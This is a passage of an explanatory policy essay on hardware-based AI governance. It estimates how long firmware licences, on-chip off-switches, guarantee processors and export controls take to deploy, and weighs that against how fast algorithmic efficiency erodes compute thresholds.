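# Can Hardware Controls on AI Arrive Before AI Progress Outdates Them?

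## What is hardware-based control of AI, and why does timing matter?

Hardware-based control of AI is the attempt to govern AI through the chips it runs on. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but the processors behind the most capable AI systems are scarce and expensive, and very few companies can make them. The United States already restricts which chips companies may sell abroad, and the European Union attaches legal duties to AI models according to how much computation went into training them. Researchers have proposed going further by inspecting data centres and building chips that limit their own use.

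Hardware controls take time to put in place, and AI keeps changing while that happens. Every control depends on assumptions about how much computing power a dangerous system needs and who can get hold of that power. If those assumptions stop being true before the control is working, the effort achieves little.

### Chips, training and the counting of operations

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work and used in data centres. Each chip uses an advanced packaging process to join logic, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of fast memory. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, with Nvidia's H100 as the reference point. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, Google's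 TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they feed a model vast amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model is one concentrated job on thousands of linked chips. Running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but the many copies in service can together use more compute (processing power) than training did.

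The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. There are two ways to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers to count operations from the model's design. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

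*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Take DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some of them work on any given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the active number at 49 billion and the training data at 33 trillion tokens. So:

*6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would inflate the answer about 33-fold.

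The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the H100's peak near 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and the usual share at 20 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, DeepSeek's total works out at about 280,000 H100-days, or some 3,100 H100s running for three months. (DeepSeek may well have used other chips; the conversion only gives a sense of scale.)

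The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run comes to 3 percent less than that. That figure leaves out later training stages, which Erben and colleagues would generally include because they also update the model's parameters. Epoch AI says even the estimates it labels "confident" could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction. DeepSeek can presumably tell from its own logs whether the model is over the threshold, but an outsider can't tell with any confidence.

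### Why regulators reach for compute

Sastry and colleagues give several reasons for governing AI through compute. Compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with enough cooling. It is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Algorithms lack this property, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Finally, compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speeds measured.

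The fourth reason is that few firms make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

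Sastry and colleagues expect rules on how people use AI, like those in most product law, but think they would fall short against the gravest risks. A thief who steals a trained model can run it on a few unmonitored chips, and a single use, such as designing a pathogen, could do harm far beyond the place where it happened. Training is the stage at which a dangerous model still needs a large, visible number of chips. The case for controlling compute rests mainly on that need, so it holds only as long as training such a model requires that much hardware.

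The four properties are weaker in practice than they sound. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, while a wider search had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The catalogue covered only large sites and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would do better. But chips can also sit in small buildings, which are harder to detect than very large ones. On quantifiability, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking them.

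### Three families of control

The first family, hardware-enabled mechanisms, consists of functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or an attached device that report on or limit how the chip is used. One design, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor". That processor could support attestations, which are signed statements about what the chip has done, and its firmware could also enforce rules, such as a cap on total training compute. Some proposals retrofit existing equipment and others need new chips. The advantage of these mechanisms is direct access to the code and data inside the chip. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes their security problems as severe and unsolved, and a flaw found after installation could mean replacing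 millions of chips.

Export limits based on chip specifications need no new hardware. A government picks a measure of performance and requires a licence to sell chips above a set level to certain destinations. The US measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the numbers it handles, so an H100 doing about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores around 16,000. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022 and keeps revising the rules. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 16 that the latest version restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and adds licence requirements for five more countries. Export limits are weakest after the sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026)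 cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is why some US policymakers now want chips whose location they can verify. Location verification is a hardware-enabled mechanism, so the families of controls overlap.

Data centre verification means checking from outside what the chips in a facility are doing without exposing its secrets. It only partly resembles nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart. Data centre inspectors would have to work from indirect signs such as power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes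 power meters and bandwidth monitors that could be installed in existing facilities but would reveal nothing about the content of a computation. It also suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together.

### Lead time and useful life

Whether any of these controls is worth building depends on its lead time and its useful life. Lead time runs from the decision to adopt a control until it covers enough chips or sites to matter, so it continues after the prototype is finished and the first units ship. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the time that new, more secure chips need to saturate the stock in use. Useful life is how long the design's assumptions stay true enough for the control to work. It starts when the designers settle those assumptions, so part of it has passed by the time anyone switches the control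 on.

If both start on the same day, then:

*years of service = useful life − lead time*

As a rule of thumb, a control's value is proportional to the time between when its coverage becomes effective and when its assumptions fail. The rule is approximate because assumptions usually fail gradually, and one year of protection at a critical moment could be worth more than five years at quieter times. But if the assumptions have already failed by the time coverage becomes effective, the control needs some other justification.

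Koopmanschap and Barten have a related idea, the "enforcement breaking point": the amount of compute below which a policy stops working. They express it in FLOP, but it converts into time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes *C* operations to train today, the control catches nothing smaller than *B*, and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year. Then:

*useful life = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(r)*

Because the number of years gained depends on the logarithm of the margin, making the control ten times as sensitive adds only a fixed number of years, however wide the margin was to begin with.

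Cheaper training can end a control's useful life, and so can the spread of chip making. Ansari identifies a "temporal constraint" on controls that depend on a few chip makers, because they have to be ready before more firms and countries can make the chips. If a control depends on both expensive training and concentrated chip making, it is useful only until the first of these conditions fails.

### Three clocks

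Hardware development, lawmaking and AI progress move at different speeds, but the complaint that policy is too slow for AI treats them as one process. Engineers have to design and test a mechanism, and then manufacturers have to build it into enough chips. Lawmakers have to agree on a rule and bring it into force. Meanwhile, AI progress raises what the best models can do and lowers the compute that any given ability requires.

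Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the second and third of these in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei grants that governments often have good reasons for going slowly, but he calls the "mismatch in timescale" with AI "very painful" and worries that the first serious policy moves are "at least a year out of step". He has a stake in the matter, since Anthropic builds the models in question and lobbies for chip export controls, but the basic observation doesn't depend on that.

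Even if a legislature acted overnight, it would still have to wait for engineers to develop the chips. Law can move faster than engineering. The November export rule, for example, is an interim final rule, a form that generally lets a US agency act first and take public comments later. Legal requirements can also be revoked without any engineering failure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

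Lead time therefore depends on whether the first two clocks run one after the other or at the same time. If engineers wait for a law before they start, the two delays add up. If they start early, the lead time is only as long as the longer delay, but they may build something that no law ends up requiring. Useful life depends mostly on the third clock.

Another drawback of starting early is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei discusses this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that detailed safety laws would probably miss the real risks, and it came to favour disclosure rules instead. The dilemma is worse for hardware because a bad assumption built into a million chips stays there until someone replaces them, whereas a legislature can amend a bad definition in a law.

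In a hypothetical example, a government concludes that a certain dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It orders a meter in every new AI chip to flag any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves a tenfold safety margin. The law passes on time, and engineers deliver full coverage in four years, as promised. Over those four years, better training methods cut the compute needed for the ability by two-thirds each year.

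The margin is gone after 2.1 years, so the control arrives almost two years too late even though nobody missed a deadline. When the last meter is installed, the ability takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the meters' threshold. A firmware update could lower the threshold to 10²⁴, but the meters would then flag a great many harmless runs, and the dangerous run would fall below the new threshold about ten weeks later. Finishing in two years instead of four would have given about five weeks of service under the original threshold. If the requirement had only halved each year, the same two-year project would have given sixteen months.

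## How long does it take to build controls into AI chips and replace the older ones?

The engineers in that example needed four years to get a meter into every chip. Published estimates for real designs range from one year to eight. Some of that range reflects uncertainty about the engineering, but much of it arises because the estimates measure different things. One covers only the time to produce a working design, while another includes the time until chips with the new feature supply most of the world's AI compute. Designing the feature and replacing the old chips are separate delays, and the second is easier to calculate.

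### From specification to shipment

A chip starts as a specification of its functions, speed and power use, and of the other parts it must work with. Designers then describe the logic in a specialised programming language, and software helps them turn this into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. *Life cycle models and security threats to a microcircuit during its development* (2023) says design takes a long time because engineers have to anticipate so many problems. Engineers can't patch a mistake in silicon, so a verification team simulates the circuits repeatedly before manufacturing begins. For a leading AI chip, the work up to this point takes roughly two years.

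The factory then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, which takes roughly three to five months on the most advanced production lines. Packaging and testing add another month or two. Engineers then spend several months running real software on the first finished chips. If they find a serious fault, they correct the layout and send it through the factory again, which can take another half a year. Volume shipments start only after the chips pass, and they increase over several quarters.

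These figures are rough and vary by company. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering timelines, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites sources that put a major architecture change at three years from design to rollout, which is about the sum of the stages.

Nvidia also releases a new generation of data-centre chip roughly once a year, which it can do only by developing several generations at once. Development takes three years, so about three generations are always in progress. If a regulator asks for a new feature in December 2026, the 2027 chip will already be in the factory and the 2028 chip will be deep in design. The 2029 chip is the earliest that could carry the feature, and only if its specification is still open. If the specification has just closed, the feature has to wait for the 2030 chip. The yearly cycle affects how long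 a feature waits for the next open specification, but it doesn't shorten the development that follows.

Smaller changes can be made faster, especially if they leave the main architecture alone. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for adding control hardware to all the leading AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips on their own schedules, so the slowest of them determines when every new chip has the feature.

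### Licences in firmware

The quickest way to control a chip is firmware licensing, which adds nothing to the chip's hardware. The chip stops working unless it holds a valid operating licence, a small file that lets it run for a set time or number of operations. The file is signed by a regulator or another authority, and it can name the chip and give an expiry date. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out that the chip needs no internet connection, since someone can bring the licence in on a drive.

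The scheme relies on security hardware that many chips already have. Secure Boot stops a chip from running firmware without the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection also blocks older versions, so an owner can't go back to firmware from before the licence check. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

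Engineers would have to write the code that checks licences and set up a service to issue them. Someone who can sign firmware for the chip would also have to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne note that this need not be the chip's main designer, because the check could run on one of the components that sit alongside an AI chip, which several companies make.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding firmware licences to current chips would take one to three years, which is long for a software update, because the licences are hard to secure. CNAS warns that companies don't usually build these commercial features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart think the licences are very unlikely to hold against a state, and they suggest adding security cameras, which would mean letting inspectors in. The same licences might be enough for a domestic company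 that has to worry about its reputation and legal trouble.

A less obvious problem is getting owners to install the new firmware. A manufacturer can distribute it for a million chips at almost no cost, but someone who bought an unrestricted chip gains nothing by adding a restriction. Rollback protection doesn't help until the new version is on the chip. Chips that haven't shipped yet are therefore the easiest to cover, and the CNAS proposal is aimed at planned exports to places where smuggling is likely. For chips already in private hands, a government would need some way to compel the update, or the manufacturer would need to be able to withhold something owners want. Without either, even a pure software control spreads only as fast as new chips sell.

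### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls firmware licensing the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by hardware, but worries that it has single points of failure. He proposes instead spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, each of which checks licences independently.

Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number that it will almost certainly never repeat, and the chip's owner sends the number to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. After verifying the signature, the block raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops doing the small part of the chip's ordinary work that the designers assigned to it, such as some of the addition or the routing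 of data between parts of the chip. A chip with many faulty parts produces useless output, so an unauthorised user would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks take up very little room. The largest part of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, at about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie counts four transistors to a gate:

*9,000 × 4 = 36,000, or about 40,000 transistors per block*

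*40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors*

*400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5 percent*

The random number generator hardly changes the total, since one published design needs only 70 transistors. Adding a ready-made circuit block bought from another company is also standard procedure for chip designers.

The off-switch would still be slow to deploy, even though it takes up only half a percent of the chip's area. The blocks have to go into a new generation of chips, so they have to wait for one whose specification is still open. Engineers must find places for thousands of them where the signals have time to spare, and auditors must check that no useful path through the chip avoids them. The manufacturer will also want a lot of testing, because a faulty block could shut down a customer's chip. Petrie gives no number of years, but says that hardware typically takes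 years to design and manufacture, and that new chips take even longer to displace old ones. On the schedule above, the first chips with the off-switch would ship in roughly three or four years.

The design also gives up flexibility. Petrie has the manufacturer wire the authority's public key permanently into the circuit. This improves security because the chip then contains no secret worth stealing, but nobody can change the key or the signature method later. If cryptographers find a weakness in the method, every block that uses it keeps that weakness for the life of the chip. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptography or, in some cases, none. That would make the control last longer, though each extra kind of block must also be designed and verified.

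### A second processor

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which, as mentioned earlier, encloses the AI chip with a guarantee processor. The processor can monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip. Because its rules are in firmware, governments don't have to settle them before the hardware ships. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the processor could block the AI chip from operating unless it receives an update about every three months. This partly solves the problem with the meters in the example, whose threshold was out of date by the time they arrived. However, flexible rules still don't make it possible to detect a training run on chips that lack the processor.

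If inspectors only want to confirm what a chip has done, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open a large number of them unnoticed. Guaranteeing what the chip will do in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because an owner willing to break an agreement openly won't care about leaving evidence.

Each of these parts is a separate engineering project. Engineers need a processor whose design outsiders can audit, an enclosure that doesn't interfere with cooling, a reliable clock, a secure way to deliver updates and a connection that gives the processor access to the AI chip's data. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements in all. Several concern the device's effect on users: it mustn't noticeably slow the links between chips, break down often or raise false alarms. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 or 2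 percent would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and 5 percent if regulations demand it. The speed requirement may be the hardest to meet. Ansari notes that published research hasn't yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board, which gives the best security but takes the longest. To retrofit one instead, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing an existing component, such as the network card, or using a spare slot. (The server trays in one of Nvidia's large racks have eight slots for storage drives, and customers may not fill them all.) A retrofitted processor can be much slower than the AI chip it monitors, so it is simpler to design and easier to produce in quantity. For a version that only reports a chip's location, Scher and Thiergart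 estimate one to two years of development, then a year to mass-produce and install the devices. But an attacker may find an added part easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one.

Rival states would also have to trust the finished chips, and establishing that trust takes time that an ordinary chip company doesn't have to plan for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes what the oversight might involve. Factory machines could stay locked to the approved design until a representative of an international body authorised a change. Each guarantee processor would undergo independent testing, with chips from every production line randomly assigned to different test sites. Inspectors would also take detailed photographs of the circuits and compare them with the plans.

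The project's own forecasts have varied. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, aimed for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the technologies between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and aimed to bring them all to at least 7 by the end of the effort. In a longer report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expected the research and development to take "several years". They mentioned a demonstration model being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which they didn't intend to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025 the project aimed to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big wave of data centre construction. A year later, Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the ideas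 that lack working prototypes. Turning a demonstration model into a device that a data centre operator will accept in every server takes much more work, so 2027 now looks very optimistic for anything beyond a pilot.

### Comparing the estimates

The published figures look further apart than they are because only some include the time for new chips to spread. This table separates that time from the time to build the controls wherever the source does. All figures are in years.

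| Source | What it covers | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Firmware licences on current chips | not separated | not separated | 1–3 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | not separated | not separated | 1–3 |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | not separated | not separated | 2–5 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee hardware built into all leading designs | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
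| CNAS, with the spread as Ansari reports it | Hardened security features on AI chips | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 |

For new chips, Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years, while the bottom row gives 5.5 to eight. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about political urgency. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments respond to AI risk as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that finding thousands of staff is easy and technical research takes up most of the time. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of their figures, which they describe as quick and preliminary. CNAS assumes only "involved technical effort" from leading firms, and says that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. So the shorter range is a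 reasonable guide to what an alarmed government might achieve, while the longer one is closer to what would happen if firms worked on the controls alongside their other projects.

The development figures are all expert judgement. Petrie and Aarne call theirs a rough estimate, and the three-year figure they mention comes from outside reports about Nvidia, not from the company. The two longest estimates are not independent, because Aarne is an author of both, so their similar upper ends of 7.9 and eight years do little to confirm each other. Petrie and Aarne's figure for the spread is firmer because it comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly each generation of Nvidia chips displaced the previous one.

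Petrie and Aarne count from the day the chip's manufacturer begins active work, so years of workshops and policy papers don't count toward the total. If the leading manufacturers all began this month, the range would run from August 2030 to late 2034. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, conclude from the long lead time that technical research "cannot be purely reactive". They want engineers to build a set of tools now so that governments can later choose whether to use them.

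### How fast new chips take over

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip carries the control. How long is it before most of the installed stock has it?

The answer depends mainly on how fast sales are growing. Let the computing power sold each year grow by a steady factor *g*, and suppose that nobody retires any chips. The total sold to date then also grows by a factor *g* each year, so after *t* years the stock is *g*^*t* times as large as it was. The old chips are all still there, but they now make up only 1 ÷ *g*^*t* of the total. The new ones are the rest:

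*share of the stock with the control = 1 − g^(−t)*

This is a share of computing power. The share of chips would be lower, because new chips are faster than old ones.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The first row below uses the 2.5-fold rate for *g*, and the others show what happens if growth slows further. The last column gives the size of the stock after three years of growth at each rate.

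| Growth in sales per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to reach 90% | Stock after 3 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 | 16 |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 88% | 3.3 | 8 |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 1.25-fold | 20% | 36% | 49% | 10.3 | 2 |

At current growth, replacement is quick by the standards of industrial equipment. The formula is also consistent with Petrie and Aarne's estimate that an old generation stops being useful for leading-edge AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. At 2.5-fold annual growth, new chips would make up 92 to 97 percent of the stock by then.

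The assumption that nobody retires old chips is close to accurate for now. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more today than it did several years ago because demand has outrun the supply of newer chips. Higher rents give owners a reason to keep old chips running. If a glut led owners to scrap them, the share of controlled chips would rise faster than the table shows.

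A bigger weakness is the assumption that every new chip has the control from the start. Manufacturers keep selling old designs for some time after newer ones appear. If they do this for a year, it delays the whole timetable by up to a year. Some manufacturers may never take part, which would cap coverage. If they supply a fifth of new computing power, for example, the controlled share can't pass 80 percent.

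Growth may also slow. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the exponential trend can continue past 2030, because AI chips would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. CNAS found that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck in their plans. Even if growth stopped completely, controlled chips would still become a large share of the stock within a few years, because after a period of 2.5-fold growth the whole stock equals only about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. With flat sales from then on, controlled chips would make up 48 percent of the stock after one year and 73 percent after three, but reaching 90 percent would take almost ten years.

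### The chips that stay behind

The share of AI chips that have controls is the right measure if a government is worried about the most powerful AI system at any given time and building such a system takes more and more chips. In that case, old chips without controls matter less each year. But the share is misleading if the government is worried about a particular dangerous ability that takes a fixed amount of compute to train. It then needs to track the number of chips without controls, which doesn't fall when new chips with controls are sold.

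A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s running for three months at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier. The world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, enough for more than 600 such runs at once even if each chip were only as fast as an H100.

Fast growth makes this worse, because companies keep buying uncontrolled chips while engineers develop the control. The last column of the table shows this effect. If development takes three years and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the uncontrolled stock will be 16 times today's when the first controlled chip ships. Three years later, the control covers 94 percent of all computing power, but the remaining 6 percent is still 16 times all the computing power that exists now. With 1.5-fold annual growth, coverage at that point is only 70 percent, but the uncontrolled remainder is much smaller, at 3.4 times today's stock.

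Only retrofits, compulsory firmware updates or retirement can shrink that remainder, and retrofitting is becoming a bigger job. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart allowed a year to make and fit the devices, but they thought the world had a few million high-performance AI chips. There are now 20.2 million, and fitting a device to each within a year would mean about 55,000 a day. One enclosure can hold several chips, and with eight in each, the rate would fall to about 7,000 enclosures a day, which a determined industry could perhaps manage. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, and the search that Koopmanschap and Barten describe left about 4.5 million of them without a known owner.

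## How fast is AI advancing, and how fast does a given ability get cheaper?

The chips left without controls become more useful as training takes less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a tenth, the same chips could support ten times as many training runs. Whether a control still works by the time it covers most chips therefore depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a given amount of compute yields.

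People quote several rates as the speed of AI progress: how fast the compute needed to train a given ability falls, how fast the price of using that ability falls, and how fast the best models improve. The useful life of a hardware control depends on the fall in training compute. The price of using AI is easier to measure but falls much faster, so estimates based on it would make that useful life look too short.

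### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The basic way to measure improvement in training methods is to compare how much compute it took to train an old model and a new one that get the same score on the same test. If the new one took half as much, its methods are twice as efficient. Such pairs are rare because developers seldom spend money on matching an old score, so researchers fit a curve to many models instead.

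Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text) from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

*loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

The other letters are constants estimated from the data. More parameters shrink the first term, and more training text shrinks the second.

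Next they added the date. In their version, *N* and *D* each count for a fixed percentage more every year, because newer methods get more out of every parameter and every token. A model from 2023 then has the loss of a larger model from 2018. The fit gives one doubling time for "effective" parameters and another for "effective" data. Because training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, the two growth rates add up:

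*1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)*

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight.

One estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, or roughly threefold, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

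The method measures algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement that growth in model size and data can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. The remainder also includes any errors in the other estimates, such as a wrong guess about how much data a company used.

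Ho and colleagues also measured only how well models predict text, mostly from Wikipedia. A regulator is more likely to worry about a model's ability to design pathogens or break into computer networks, and nobody has comparable data over time on the compute those abilities require. That compute could fall faster or slower than the compute required for text prediction.

### Larger runs gain more

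The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which newer methods help large models more than small ones. These versions fit the data almost as well, so the researchers couldn't tell which assumption was right.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual innovations by experiment. Its baseline was the LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer. With all the tested innovations combined, matching the ability a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a few seconds, took only about 7.9 times less compute than with the baseline. At the level a transformer reaches with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction might be 20-fold. Halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would reduce it by a factor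 in the tens of thousands.

They reconcile the two results by showing that the savings grow with scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the switch would supply a factor of about 760 and everything else a factor of about 13. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. The figures for large runs rest partly on extrapolation from much smaller experiments, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

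This pattern is a problem for thresholds around 10²⁵ FLOP, because compute savings have been largest for large training runs. It also means that "threefold a year" is an average over a very uneven history. A safety margin might last for years while researchers make small refinements, and then one new architecture could remove most of it.

For someone with few chips, however, the same pattern is a handicap. The usual method of measuring efficiency amounts to a simple formula, in which *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

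*C = A × T*

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets an extreme alternative beside it:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

If a developer has *A* = 10 and *T* = 10, both formulas put ability at 100. If the algorithms then improve to *A* = 100 while compute stays the same, the usual formula gives 1,000, but the alternative still gives 100, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. If the alternative formula were right, limits on compute would keep working however much the algorithms improved. The real world is presumably somewhere between the two.

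The paper also raises a less reassuring explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their growing budgets made those methods worth finding. If so, a control that limited compute would give them a reason to look for methods that work on small budgets, and the historical pattern would stop being a good guide just when regulators were relying on it.

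### Where the savings come from

A better architecture gets more from each operation. The transformer is the main example, and the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more recent one. These savings appear directly in the FLOP count, which depends on the number of active parameters.

Better data reduces the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given ability. Developers filter out repetitive or low-quality text and add material written like a textbook. Two runs with identical FLOP counts can therefore produce models of quite different ability, and a regulator who knows the size of the model and the number of chips can't tell how good the data was.

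Post-training covers what developers do to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it on worked examples, prompting it to reason in steps or letting it search through many possible answers. Ho and colleagues left all of this out, so their rate is probably too low for practical tasks. Some of these techniques need very little training compute because they use more compute at inference instead. New techniques can also appear years after a model is trained, so a model that was harmless when its training ended may gain a dangerous ability without another large run for a meter to detect.

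Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can reach much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Because somebody has to train the teacher first, distillation does little to reduce the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time, but it greatly reduces the compute needed to reach it again if the second developer can get access to the teacher's outputs. A threshold that counts only the student's training run leaves out the teacher's training, which used most of the compute.

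These savings multiply when they are independent, so a twofold gain from architecture and a twofold gain from data make a fourfold gain together. In practice they overlap, since a distilled model also learns from better data, so combining separate estimates would exaggerate the total.

### Why the price of AI falls faster

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

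That example works out at about 80-fold a year, well above the average. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject. It is seven- to tenfold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a harder one.

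All these figures concern inference. The cost of answering a question is roughly:

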